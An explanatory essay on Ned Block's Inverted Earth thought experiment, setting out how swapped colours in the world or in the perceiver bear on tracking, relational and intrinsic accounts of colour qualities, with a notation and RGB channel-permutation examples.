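# Inverted Earth and swapped colour channels: what makes a colour quality the one it is

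## What is swapped, and what could fix the identity of a colour quality

Inverted Earth is a thought experiment about colour experience that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1990, crediting the idea to Gilbert Harman. Every object on Inverted Earth has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth, and a visitor's lenses cancel the difference. In related cases, colours are also swapped systematically, either in the things seen or somewhere in the perceiver. A programmer can easily build a machine version by reordering the red, green and blue values that enter an image-recognition network. All these cases bear on what makes a colour quality the one it is.

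A ripe tomato is red and the lawn it lies on is green. Those are facts about the tomato and the grass, but a person's state when seeing the tomato also differs from their state when seeing the grass, and this is a difference in *mental quality*. Philosophers often call such a quality a "quale" (plural "qualia"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains qualia as properties that sort experiences by what it is like to have them, and notes some confusing rival uses. Fred Dretske applied the word to the colours of objects, while Daniel Dennett took qualia to be private and ineffable by definition and then dismissed them as an invention of philosophers. The term "mental quality" does not imply that the qualities belong to objects, or that they are private and ineffable. It also does not imply consciousness. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of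 mental qualities*, argues that people can tell stimuli apart without being aware of perceiving them, and that mental qualities are involved in those cases too.

### The inverted spectrum and its converse

The best-known puzzle about swapped mental qualities is the inverted spectrum. John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and both would sort flowers without error. Nobody could discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another's body to look. (Locke thought that people's ideas are mostly alike, but did not give his reasons.) Ludwig Wittgenstein later imagined a swap within one person, who announces one day that everything red looks blue and everything blue looks red.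 A common modern version rotates the hue circle by half a turn, so that reds swap with greens and blues with yellows. Philosophers use the inverted spectrum mainly against theories that define experiences by their causes and effects. The name is slightly misleading, because only the perceiver's states are swapped, while the spectrum and the colours of objects stay the same.

An inverted spectrum keeps the world fixed and varies the perceiver. Inverted Earth does the reverse, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the converse case. On Inverted Earth, the sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green, but snow is still white, coal is still black, and the light is the same as on Earth. The visitor's lenses turn each colour back before it reaches the retina, so the visitor's brain receives the same input as before and the visitor notices no difference.

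### Three accounts of what fixes a quality

These swaps separate things that normally go together: a perceiver's state, its similarities to the perceiver's other states, and the external colour that causes it. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes the quality of seeing red the quality it is.

On a *relational account*, a mental quality is the one it is because of its place in a *quality space*, which orders the perceiver's qualities by similarity. The quality of seeing red is the one with a particular set of relations to all the other colours, such as being close to orange and far from green. Rosenthal holds a view of this kind, on which each quality has a unique location among the qualities of its sense. He would build the space from what the perceiver can tell apart, and he says other recent proposals build it from people's introspective judgments of similarity.

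On a *tracking account*, the quality of seeing red is the one it is because of the external property that the state registers, either now or in virtue of its history. In *Tracking representationalism*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2013) survey the best-known family of such views, which they associate with William Lycan, Dretske and Michael Tye.

On an *intrinsic account*, the quality of an internal state depends only on what the state is in itself, not on what it resembles or what causes it. David Papineau defends such an account in *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021). Mendelovici, reviewing the book, quotes its thesis that conscious sensory properties are "intrinsic qualitative properties of people".

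### Representational content and the surroundings

Most tracking accounts rely on *representational content*. When a person sees the tomato, their experience represents something red and round nearby, and what it represents is its content. Content can be accurate or inaccurate. Under a pink lamp, for example, the person's experience may represent a white wall as pink. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, distinguishes the "colour-feeling" aspect of an experience, which corresponds to its mental quality, from its "colour-representing" aspect, the part of its content that concerns colour. Many inversion cases are attempts to separate the two aspects.

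Many philosophers hold that content depends partly on the surroundings, a position they call externalism. The classic argument for it began with words, in Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is not H2O but another compound, which he calls XYZ. The two liquids are indistinguishable at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have analysed them, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have matched in every thought and feeling. Yet Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ. So what goes on in a speaker's head does not by itself determine what the word applies to.

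Putnam's second example is closer in form to a colour swap. On this Twin Earth, molybdenum is as common as aluminium is on Earth, manufacturers make pots and pans from it, and the names of the two metals are swapped. Two speakers who aren't metallurgists, one on each planet, could be in the same psychological state when they talk about their "aluminium" pans, but they would be talking about different metals.

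The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* traces how philosophers carried the argument from words to beliefs. Oscar believes that water quenches thirst. His double has never met any water or heard of it from anyone, so he believes something else, which is true under different conditions. (The two men cannot be perfect copies, since a human body is about 60% water, but philosophers set that aside.)

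Externalists disagree about which facts about the surroundings determine what an internal state represents. According to causal and informational theories, a state represents what it depends on in normal conditions, so roughly, it represents red if red things reliably cause it. According to teleological theories, a state represents what evolution or design gave it the function of indicating. A tracking account of colour qualities can adopt either idea, and the choice matters a great deal for a perceiver who has recently moved from one planet to the other.

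Some critics of the argument reply that XYZ might be another kind of water. Others grant that the twins' beliefs differ in one kind of content but add a second, narrow kind that the twins share. Still, in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 58% of 1,514 philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, against 26% for internalism. They were more divided about perceptual experience, with 39% favouring representationalism, which ties an experience's qualities to its content, and 15% favouring qualia theory. Externalism about content does not by itself imply externalism about mental qualities, since a philosopher can consistently say that the surroundings fix what an experience represents and that its quality is intrinsic.

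### A notation for the swaps

Let x be the colour that an object has on Earth. A *world recolouring* W is a systematic change in the colours of the things seen, so that the object's counterpart has the colour W(x). A *sensor swap* S is a systematic change between the light received and the signal that goes on for processing. Block's lenses count as a sensor swap even though they sit in front of the retina, and so would crossed nerves or a line of software. The processor, which may be a visual brain or an artificial network, then receives

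S(W(x)).

In an ordinary world W changes nothing, and with ordinary sensors S changes nothing.

A camera might record a patch of tomato skin as (200, 40, 30), which means a lot of red light, little green and even less blue. If W exchanges red and blue, the counterpart tomato's values are (30, 40, 200), a strong blue, and an ordinary sensor passes those numbers on. If S also exchanges red and blue, it turns them back into (200, 40, 30), and the processor receives the same values it would have received from a red tomato on Earth.

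If S undoes W, then S(W(x)) = x for every colour x, so the input is unchanged and no later stage of processing can detect a difference. This is the visitor's situation on Inverted Earth.

The other consequence is that if W and S are the same exchange and only one is applied, the input doesn't show which one. A recoloured world with normal sensors gives W(x), and a normal world with swapped sensors gives S(x). For the tomato, both are (30, 40, 200).

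A red tomato on Earth produces the signal (200, 40, 30), and so does a blue tomato on the recoloured planet after both exchanges. A tracking account allows the colour qualities to differ between the two cases, even though everything from the sensor's output inward is the same. An intrinsic account rules this out, as does a relational account that bases its similarities only on the perceiver's internal states.

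The notation does not cover every inverted spectrum. Locke put the difference in the structure of the sense organs, which makes it a sensor swap, but a philosopher may equally put it in the processor, at some stage after S.

### Six ways to reorder an image

A computer typically stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 that give the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should emit at that point. The red numbers of all the pixels together make up the red *channel*, which is a complete grey-scale picture, and likewise for green and blue. Three equal numbers give a grey, with black at (0, 0, 0) and white at (255, 255, 255), while full red plus full green gives yellow. The order of the channels is a convention, and some software puts blue first, so a programmer who mixes up two conventions can swap red and blue by accident.

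A *channel permutation* reorders the three numbers in the same way at every pixel. There are six, including the one that leaves the order unchanged. Their effect is easiest to see on this format's hue circle, where red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300.

| Reordering | Tomato pixel (200, 40, 30) becomes | Effect on the hue circle |
|---|---|---|
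| None | (200, 40, 30) | None |
| Exchange red and green | (40, 200, 30) | Reflection; yellow and blue stay |
| Exchange red and blue | (30, 40, 200) | Reflection; green and magenta stay |
| Exchange green and blue | (200, 30, 40) | Reflection; red and cyan stay |
| Cycle: red to green, green to blue, blue to red | (30, 200, 40) | Turn by 120 degrees |
| Cycle: red to blue, blue to green, green to red | (40, 30, 200) | Turn by 120 degrees the other way |

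A reflection leaves two opposite hues unchanged and swaps the others across the line between them, so its effect varies a lot between objects. Exchanging red and blue turns the tomato blue but barely changes the lawn, since a grass pixel of (60, 140, 40) becomes (40, 140, 60), a slightly cooler green. A cycle changes every hue, but all six reorderings leave greys unchanged because their three values are equal. Lightness can change, at least for human eyes, because full blue looks much darker than full green.

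Exchanging the same two channels twice restores the input, but if W cycles all three, the sensor swap must be the opposite cycle to restore it. Applying the same cycle twice would move red to green and then to blue.

None of the six reorderings produces Block's half-turn to complementary colours. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), has one full channel, while its complement on this circle, cyan, (0, 255, 255), has two, and reordering channels can't change how many are full. Block's pairs are slightly different, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. The red-green exchange swaps the first pair but leaves blue and yellow unchanged. A photographic negative, which subtracts every number from 255, turns hues by 180 degrees, but it also makes snow black, and the snow on Block's planet is white. Subtracting each number from the sum of the pixel's largest and smallest numbers also turns hues by 180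 degrees, and it leaves greys unchanged. This operation takes the tomato to (30, 190, 200), but it is not a reordering of channels.

A permuted photograph also differs from a photograph of a recoloured world. Each channel of a pixel is roughly the product of the surface's reflectance and the light falling on it, so permuting the pixels recolours the light as well as the tomato, whereas the light on Inverted Earth is the same as on Earth. This makes no difference in neutral light, but suppose an evening light has full red, 80% of the green and half of the blue. The tomato now gives (200, 32, 15), which the red-blue exchange turns into (15, 32, 200). A tomato whose skin is actually blue, giving (30, 40, 200) in neutral light, would give (30, 32, 100) in the same evening light, a much duller blue. White walls should also take on the evening's orange tint, but they come out bluish in the permuted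 photograph.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* mentions further complications, such as light that bounces off one coloured object onto another. It also points out that in reddish light the green peppers of Inverted Earth would look darker than their red counterparts do on Earth. Permuting the colours of photographs after they are taken is therefore an exact sensor swap, but it only approximates recolouring the world.

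## Block's traveller to Inverted Earth

If a traveller visits a planet where colours are swapped, wearing lenses that cancel the swap, their brain receives the same input as before. Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, used this case to argue against the computational approach to the mind, and claimed that it makes a stronger argument than the inverted spectrum. If he is right, a person's experiences can keep all their colour qualities while coming to represent different colours, so a colour quality must be something other than what the experience represents.

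### Harman's version

Bartlett recounts in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that Harman, who was on the other side of the dispute from Block, introduced the example in 1982 to illustrate a tracking account. An inhabitant of Inverted Earth puts on colour-inverting lenses and adapts to them perfectly. When this person looks up at the sky, their experience has the same physical basis as that of a normal person looking at the sky on Earth. Harman nevertheless wrote that the sky looks orange to the inhabitant of Inverted Earth and blue to the person on Earth. He concluded that an experience's colour quality depends on its function in a normal setting, and that its intrinsic character and physical basis don't determine it.

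Block's traveller wears lenses to rule out a bodily explanation of a change in colour quality. If a traveller without lenses exclaimed that everything had changed colour, something in their body must have caused the remark, and an opponent of Harman could attribute the changed quality to that bodily change. A visitor to Putnam's Twin Earth needs no lenses, because XYZ looks just like water.

Block credited Harman with the example but did not mention what Harman had used it for. Bartlett thinks the omission misled later writers about the burden of proof. They treated Inverted Earth as an attempted counterexample that tracking theorists only had to rebut, although Harman, a tracking theorist himself, had offered it as support for their view. Block and Harman agree about the lenses, the unchanged physical basis and the changed content, and disagree only about how the sky looks.

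### The journey, stage by stage

On Block's planet, both the colours and the words for them are swapped, so an inhabitant who is asked the colour of the yellow sky truthfully answers "Blue!" Speaks (2007), in *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism*, quotes Block's explanation of why this answer is true. If linguists took an inhabitant to a neutral place, with unfamiliar plants and a sky of unknown colour, they would conclude that this speaker's "red" means green and "blue" means yellow. A paint shop on Earth that receives an order from Inverted Earth for "green paint" should send red paint.

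A team of mad scientists then knocks the traveller out, inserts colour-inverting lenses in their eyes, changes their body's pigments and puts them in the place of a counterpart, whose life on Inverted Earth has matched theirs in everything except the colours of things. W and S now both exchange complementary colours, so they cancel out. The new pigments are necessary because the traveller's body comes from Earth, so W has not affected it. An unaltered pink foot would look pale green, because its light would arrive as S(x) after passing through the lenses. Once the scientists have turned the foot pale green, it looks pink.

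The traveller wakes up and notices no difference. The yellow sky looks blue, and the neighbours call it "blue". Block adds that the traveller's brain may have exactly the physiological properties it would have had at home. The colours of things, the sensors and the meanings of the neighbours' words differ from those at home, but the signal from the sensors and everything downstream of it are the same.

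The traveller's thoughts have not changed either, so some of them are now false. A traveller who thinks that the sky is as blue as ever has the same thought they would have had at home the day before, but now it is false. A native who uses the same words has a different thought, which is true.

W and S do not change over the following decades. The traveller lives among yellow skies and red lawns and talks about them with people whose "blue" means yellow. Block holds that these surroundings eventually shift the contents of the traveller's mental states to match those of the natives. The last two columns of the table give Block's verdicts on the traveller's experience of the sky.

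| Stage | Colour of the sky | Signal behind the lenses | How the sky looks | What the experience represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home on Earth | Blue | As from a blue sky | Blue | Blue, correctly |
| First day on Inverted Earth | Yellow | As from a blue sky | Blue | Blue, wrongly |
| After fifty years there | Yellow | As from a blue sky | Blue | Yellow, correctly |

### Why the contents should shift

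Block supports the shift with an analogy he owes to the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose the traveller could recognise Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, before the journey. On Inverted Earth they see her double and mistakenly think "That's Margaret Thatcher". But if they keep seeing the double long enough, their judgements come to be about the double and so become correct. Block thinks colour words and colour judgements change in the same way. In his example, someone whom the scientists kidnap at 15 uses "red" to mean green fifty years later, as the natives do.

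A causal theory of content gives the same result without the analogy, because green things now reliably put the traveller in the state that red things caused on Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this step of Block's argument relies on roughly this kind of causal externalism.

In 1996 Block amended the story to meet the objection that a traveller who doesn't know about the move cannot have decided to use words as the new community does, so the old meanings might persist. In the amended version, which Bartlett describes, the traveller knows about the journey and the lenses and chooses to adopt the local language and concepts.

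This makes the shift in what the traveller's words mean very plausible. But the argument also needs a shift in what their experiences represent, and the Thatcher analogy supports this less well because it concerns judgements about who someone is. One reply that Speaks lists for Block's opponents is that the contents of the traveller's words and beliefs might change while the contents of perception stay the same. This reply is available to philosophers who tie perceptual content to evolutionary history, but not to those who hold a causal theory of perceptual content, since that theory implies that perceptual content will shift. The argument is therefore much stronger against some tracking accounts than against others.

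### Same quality, different content

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. When the traveller looks at the sky after fifty years on Inverted Earth, their internal states are the same as when they looked at the sky on Earth.
2. If the internal states are the same, so is the colour quality.
3. So the sky of Inverted Earth has the same quality for the traveller as the sky of Earth had.
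4. On Earth the traveller's experience represented the sky as blue, and after fifty years on Inverted Earth it represents the sky as yellow.
5. So two experiences can have the same colour quality and different colour contents, and the quality is not the content.

A tracking theorist who accepts step 4 has to resist step 2, which Block (1995), in *Qualia*, supports in two ways. The first is the principle that qualities cannot differ unless brains differ, or, in philosophers' terms, that qualities *supervene* on the brain. Block thinks a materialist should accept this anyway, but a tracking account denies it, so an opponent can object that Block has assumed what he set out to prove. The second, which makes no claim about the brain, is that the traveller wakes up in a stranger's bed on another planet and notices no difference. A person could hardly miss an exchange of blue and yellow.

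The waking scene does not show that the qualities stay the same for decades, as Block needs them to. On the first morning the contents have not yet shifted, so a tracking theorist can agree that everything looks the same. Block can say that the traveller would notice no change on any morning in those decades, and that an exchange of colours could not happen unnoticed. Bartlett mentions a similar observation by Robert Stalnaker, that a traveller who learned of the move later would be unable to say when it had happened. Tracking theorists have mainly disputed whether people's memories can be trusted on this point.

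### Same content, different quality

The argument so far compares the traveller's experiences of the sky on Earth and on Inverted Earth. It counts against the view that quality and content are the same thing. It does not yet count against the more cautious view that experiences with the same content always have the same quality, because these two experiences differ in content. According to Bartlett, Michael Tye and Brian McLaughlin both pointed this out. Bartlett answers them with a comparison between different kinds of object, which Fiona Macpherson made in 2005.

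Tomatoes on Earth and grass on Inverted Earth are both red. When the traveller saw a tomato at home, their experience represented red, and after fifty years away their experience of the grass also represents red. But the tomato looked red, whereas the lenses make the grass look green. The two experiences therefore have the same colour content but different qualities, which is incompatible with the cautious view.

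In *Inverted earth*, Speaks (2009) reaches the same result with yellow and blue. After the shift, a blue object on Inverted Earth gives the traveller an experience with the quality that yellow things had at home. That experience represents blue, as the experience of a blue thing on Earth did, but the two differ in quality. Speaks distinguishes two theses that people tend to conflate. He uses "intentionalism" for the thesis that there is no difference in quality without a difference in content, and "converse intentionalism" for the thesis that there is no difference in content without a difference in quality. The two skies are a counterexample to converse intentionalism, and the tomato and the grass are a counterexample to intentionalism.

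The notation shows why one journey supplies both cases. The two skies have different colours, x and W(x), but send the same signal past the lenses. The tomato and the grass are both red, but the eye passes this colour on as red without lenses and as S(red), which is green, with them. For all four experiences, Block holds that quality depends on the signal and content depends, in the long run, on the colour outside.

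Suppose the natives of Inverted Earth have eyes and brains like those of people on Earth. The yellow sky then looks yellow to them and blue to the traveller, although after fifty years they all mean the same by their words and describe the sky correctly. So on Block's view, the old traveller and a native are like the pair Locke imagined, whose colour qualities are inverted relative to each other though neither person is mistaken.

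### Roles that reach into the world

Block's other target is *functionalism*, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. A functionalist must decide how far this role extends. Block calls a role *long-arm* if its inputs and outputs include real things in the world, and *short-arm* if it stops at the skin.

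On a long-arm account, roughly, an experience has the quality of seeing red if and only if red things cause it in the right circumstances and the person uses it properly in thinking about red things and acting on them. After the traveller's fifty years on Inverted Earth, the state that fits this description is the one that red grass causes. It guides the traveller's thoughts about red things and helps them pick red things out. But if Block is right about how the grass looks, this state has the quality of seeing green, even though it plays the role of seeing red.

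Block accepts a long-arm account of the *content* of looking red. A note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that he is describing content in the passage where he states the account. He calls his own position "quasi-functional" because he thinks a long-arm role settles what an experience represents but leaves its quality unexplained.

In *Qualia*, Block describes a practical test of the difference in function. He now compares a person on Earth with their identical twin, who received inverting lenses as a newborn and grew up with adoptive parents on Inverted Earth. Each twin looks at the sky and says "How blue!", and at that moment their brains could match molecule for molecule. Each then has to pick the matching sample from a set of Munsell chips, standard colour samples made on Earth and not recoloured. The twin on Earth picks a blue chip. The other twin picks a yellow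 one, because it sends that twin the same signal as the yellow sky.

None of this applies to short-arm roles, because the journey doesn't change them. The incoming signals, the processing and the commands to the muscles are the same on both planets. Strictly, the boundary has to run just behind the lenses, since the light that reaches the front of the eye has changed. A short-arm functionalist will agree with Block that the traveller's qualities stay the same, and will say this is because their short-arm roles do.

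Block therefore needs a separate argument against short-arm theories, and he asks which purely internal role could distinguish an experience of red from one of green. The natural answer appeals to beliefs, such as the belief that blood is red. Against this, he imagines a person who grew up in a room where a computer changes the colours so that nothing keeps its colour for more than ten seconds. This person would have no lasting beliefs about which things are red or green, but could still see both colours. The example works against a theory that defines colour qualities by beliefs about the colours of familiar things, but not against a relational account based on similarity, since the person could still see that a red patch is more similar to an orange one than to a green one.

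### Why the swap is outside the head

Philosophers had long tried to separate colour quality from function by imagining a swap inside one person. Block's version has four stages. A person begins with normal colour vision. They then have colour-inverting lenses put in their eyes, and say that grass looks red and blood looks green. After a confused period they adapt and spontaneously call blood "red" again, though they remember that grass used to look the way blood looks now. Finally, they lose their memory of the time before the lenses. The person now functions as they did at the start, but their colour qualities are supposedly inverted.

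The adaptation is the problem, because someone who now calls blood "red" without hesitation, and reacts to it as they always did, may simply have gone back to seeing it as they used to. The memory that suggests otherwise could be wrong, and after the amnesia even that evidence is gone. Daniel Dennett rejects the second and third stages, Georges Rey the third, and Stephen White the fourth. Block considers the third the most vulnerable, because a functionalist can doubt that the look of red things would survive so much change in the person's responses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought he could answer such criticisms on their own terms, but he designed Inverted Earth to avoid them.

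The traveller to Inverted Earth has nothing to adapt to, because they receive x from the start. The person in the four-stage story receives S(x), so their brain has to change before they can talk and act normally again.

A swap between two people has a different weakness, which is that a functionalist can deny that their colour qualities differ. Suppose that red things cause one pattern of activity in a visual area of your brain and another pattern in mine, and that green things do the reverse. The functionalist can reply that an experience depends on a larger brain state than the pattern in that one area, and that this larger state includes the tendency to class the thing seen with blood and fire engines. Your brain and mine would then have the same experience in two different ways. Block concedes that this leaves the defender of the inverted spectrum "stymied". The case of the twins under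 their two skies avoids this problem because their whole brains match, so it doesn't matter whether one compares small areas or large ones.

Block also uses Inverted Earth to avoid an objection from the philosopher C. L. Hardin, who holds that red is intrinsically warm and green intrinsically cool. If so, a person whose experiences of red and green were swapped would either behave differently from other people or have an incoherent experience of cool red. The traveller's colour qualities are not swapped, so whatever looked warm on Earth has a counterpart that looks warm on Inverted Earth.

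### Could there be such a planet?

Block had good reason to leave black and white as they are. If black and white objects had also swapped colours on Inverted Earth, and the lenses swapped them back, the traveller would know at once that something was wrong. The recolouring would change surfaces but not shadows or glints. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explain that the gap between two pieces of fruit in a bowl would still be dark, and the glint on a shiny pepper would still be bright. The lenses would make the gap look bright and the glint look dark.

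In 2007 Justin Broackes raised a more fundamental difficulty. He argued that black and white could not be exchanged, because they are tied in different ways to illumination, shadow and visibility. He thought this was also a problem for the colours that Block does exchange. The most saturated yellow is light and the most saturated blue is dark, so in his view yellow and blue could not change places unless light and dark could as well. On Inverted Earth, for example, a ripe lemon would have to be a blue as light and vivid as lemon yellow, and human colour vision has no such blue.

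Hues raise a similar problem. People can distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, a half-turn of the hue circle would therefore send some distinct bluish reds to the same yellowish green. Lenses can cancel a recolouring only if the recolouring keeps different colours different. If W gives two flowers the same colour, no S that works on colour alone can make them look different.

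Rainbows would also be a problem. Ordinary raindrops would spread the unchanged sunlight into an ordinary rainbow with red on the outside, and the lenses would make that outer band look green. Block could stipulate that rainbows have the opposite colours as well, but then the water or the laws of optics would have to differ. He makes some similar concessions in *Qualia*, where he asks readers to assume that the victim knows nothing about the science of colour. He also suggests that anyone who finds the planet impossible should imagine two people who grew up in separate rooms, where everything in one room has the complementary colour of its counterpart in the other. The rooms would have no rainbows, but a lemon in a room raises the same difficulty as a lemon on a planet.

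Block's main reply to objections from human physiology is that the argument doesn't depend on humans, because there could be people very much like us, with colour vision and colour sensations, whose physiology allowed a perfect exchange of colours. He suggests that genetic engineering might produce such people. He adapted the reply from Sydney Shoemaker, who had used it to defend the inverted spectrum. Functionalists could hardly accept that human experiences are functional states while the experiences of these people are not.

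Alex Byrne, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, answers that this reply removes what made the case attractive. Inverted Earth seemed to need little beyond known biology, some unusual lenses and a long trip. If it also needs an invented species, it is about as outlandish as other imagined cases that make trouble for functionalism more simply. One of these is the philosophers' "zombie", a creature that functions just as a person does but has no conscious experience. Byrne also doubts that the argument would work against a properly developed functional theory, because Block only sketches the long-arm account. A fuller theory might include the many small ways in which life on a biologically possible Inverted Earth would differ from life at home, and might then imply that the state caused by red grass does not have the role of seeing red.

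Byrne's points are convincing about functionalism in general, but they matter less for the identity of a particular colour quality. A zombie has no conscious colour experience, so it can't help anyone decide what makes the quality of seeing red differ from the quality of seeing green. The argument about content requires only a pair of experiences with the same colour content but different colour qualities, such as those of the tomato and the red grass, not a whole life without a telltale rainbow or an impossible blue lemon. Byrne allows, in the notes to the entry, that the complications about lighting might not matter much for that argument.

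## Could the traveller's colour qualities change with the planet?

Block's argument works only if the traveller's experience of the sky changes in content but keeps its quality. A tracking theorist can reply that the quality changes too, so the sky of Inverted Earth eventually looks yellow to the traveller, or that neither changes, so the traveller sees a yellow sky as blue for the rest of their life. These replies belong to different versions of the tracking account, which have different implications for three residents of Inverted Earth.

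Three people on Inverted Earth are looking at the same yellow sky through colour-inverting lenses. One is a newcomer who arrived last night, another is the traveller, who has lived there for fifty years, and the third is a native who has eyes and a brain like those of people on Earth and has worn the lenses since birth. Because of the lenses, their visual systems are all in the same state, the one that a blue sky produces in ordinary people on Earth.

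### Which circumstances count

Pautz rejects tracking accounts, but in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* he says the best argument for them concerns shape. A person who sees or hallucinates a tomato has an experience of something round. The pattern of firing neurons behind the experience isn't round, so why does it represent roundness and not some other shape? A tracking theorist can answer that round things cause this pattern in normal conditions. For the sake of uniformity, the theorist then treats colours the same way and identifies redness with a property of surfaces, such as their *reflectance*, the proportion of light they reflect at each wavelength.

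In *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, Bain (2007) gives a second argument, which assumes that colours are objective properties of things. Bain imagines an undiscovered people whose corneas have a natural extra layer that works exactly like inverting lenses. They evolved among the same colours as everyone else, and they use colour words and sort objects in the same way. One of them and an ordinary person look at a red cube. If content depended only on what happens inside the head, one would represent the cube as red and the other as green. At most one could be right, but their relations to the world are so symmetrical that nothing could show which. Bain concludes that both represent the cube as red, and so that content depends partly on the surroundings.

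Tracking accounts share a schema, which Bain states roughly like this: a state represents a property F if and only if, in circumstances C, the state would occur when, only when, and because something F was in view. Theorists differ over C, which might be the circumstances typical for the perceiver, those in which the perceiver's species evolved, or those in which nothing has interfered with the perceiver. For each choice of C, the table shows which colour each resident's experience of the yellow sky represents. It includes a fourth resident, from a species that evolved with inverting lenses in its eyes.

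| Resident | Typical circumstances | Circumstances of evolution | No interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Traveller after fifty years | Yellow | Blue | Blue |
| Native with lenses since birth | Yellow | Blue | Blue |
| Native of a species that evolved with lenses | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

Harman's and Block's views belong in the first column, though Block holds his only about content. Dretske put forward the evolutionary version in 1995. Tye has changed his view. In a 2000 book he spent nearly twelve pages on a possible defence of the typical-circumstances version before settling on the absence of interference. By 2012, as Pautz notes in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, he had adopted a historical theory similar to Dretske's. Commentators disagree about Lycan's 1996 book. Bain groups it with Dretske's, while Bartlett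 finds that it doesn't commit to a particular theory.

### A change that nobody notices

On the typical-circumstances version, the sky slowly comes to look yellow to the traveller. This view is attractive because the traveller ends up seeing colours correctly. Someone who has picked out yellow things for fifty years without a mistake does not have to count as suffering from an illusion, and neither does the native who has worn lenses since birth. The obvious difficulty is that the traveller will insist the sky looks the way it always did.

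Lycan and Tye answered that the traveller's memories would shift too. If the surroundings fix the content of memories as well as experiences, then by the fiftieth year the traveller remembers Earth's sky as yellow. The present sky also looks yellow, so the traveller finds no difference.

Block replied in *Mental Paint and Mental Latex* (1996) and again in *Mental Paint* (2003). The titles compare the qualities of an experience to the paint an artist uses to depict something. He saw no reason to distrust the traveller's long-term memories. As Bartlett reports, he also thought it "a bit pathetic" to defend an externalist view of experience by assuming the same view of how people remember experience. Block's underlying idea is that noticing a difference depends on the quality of an experience, whereas its content can change purely because of things outside the person.

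Bain thinks the charge of circularity is mistaken. Block in effect challenged tracking theorists to explain how the traveller could be so wrong, and they are entitled to answer with the explanation that would be available if their theory were true. Block also thinks the traveller can be mistaken. If the traveller says that the sky looks the same colour as it always did, and means this as a claim about content, the claim is false on Block's view. Block therefore has to explain why the traveller can be wrong about content but not about quality, without assuming that content and quality are distinct.

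Bain also thinks that Block's position makes colour qualities oddly elusive. Block allows that they might vary a lot between normal people who all mean the same by "red". On his view, then, someone who says that a tomato looks red reports only the content of their experience, and he accepts that its phenomenal character "is not expressible in English". Bain finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that the look of a tomato is familiar and easy to report.

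Even if the memory reply is legitimate, it needs a believable account of how the traveller's experience changes, and Macpherson (2005) argues in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism* that there isn't one. If the change is gradual, then at some point, perhaps in the third year, the traveller's experience of the sky represents blue and yellow equally, or neither, and it is hard to say how the sky looks. This problem persuaded Tye to abandon the typical-circumstances version. Bill Brewer suggested that colours might "seep out" of the traveller's experience and leave it black, white and grey for a time, but the traveller would almost certainly notice this.

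If the change is sudden, the traveller should notice it. Macpherson's example is a frequent flyer who shuttles between the planets, wears the lenses only on Inverted Earth, and changes them in a grey room. During a very short trip, the flyer constantly pictures the sky they have just left. If the flyer's experiences switch content on each planet, the mental picture has to switch from blue to yellow, or back, while the flyer attends to it, without the flyer being able to tell. Tye himself ruled out such unnoticeable changes within a single setting. He could say instead that a flyer's states don't reliably track either colour, but then he would have to explain how the sky looks to someone whose experience represents no colour.

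People sometimes miss large changes in what they see. In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting passes in a basketball film failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk across the court. Macpherson replies that such failures happen only under special conditions, like a blink, a distraction or a very slow change, and that she knew of no study in which the colours of a whole scene had been inverted.

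Bain defends both a gradual change and a sudden one. He defends the gradual change by appealing to vagueness. A balding man passes through a stage at which he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and nobody needs a third word for his condition. Similarly, "looks yellow to the traveller" might have borderline cases. He defends the sudden change by applying the memory reply again, this time to memories of memories. If the traveller thinks a memory hasn't changed, they are relying on a memory of that memory, which has also changed.

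The appeal to vagueness is more convincing for baldness than for the sky. A balding man has a definite number of hairs, whether or not we call him bald. The traveller's causal history is just as definite, but on Bain's view the quality of the experience is its content. If that content is indefinite between blue and yellow, then so is how the sky looks, even though the traveller seems to see one clear, vivid colour.

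In 1991, Paul Boghossian and David Velleman further objected that if the traveller can be wrong about whether the sky looks the way it used to, the traveller cannot know how it looks now. Bain's reply to this objection is stronger. If the contents of the traveller's thoughts change along with those of their experiences, the judgement "the sky looks blue" comes to mean that the sky looks yellow, which on this version it does. The traveller can also still tell the sky from lemons at a glance, so the error about the past is a failure of memory and doesn't show that they can't tell one colour from another.

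### What a tracking theorist has to prove

The memory reply is meant to show that the traveller's report proves nothing. According to Bartlett, this is not enough. Tracking theorists present Inverted Earth as a relative of Twin Earth, which persuades people because it seems plausible in its own right that the twins are thinking about different liquids. For Inverted Earth to persuade in the same way, tracking theorists have to give some reason to think that the sky really does come to look yellow. The memory reply doesn't provide one, since it shows at most that the traveller wouldn't notice if the sky came to look yellow.

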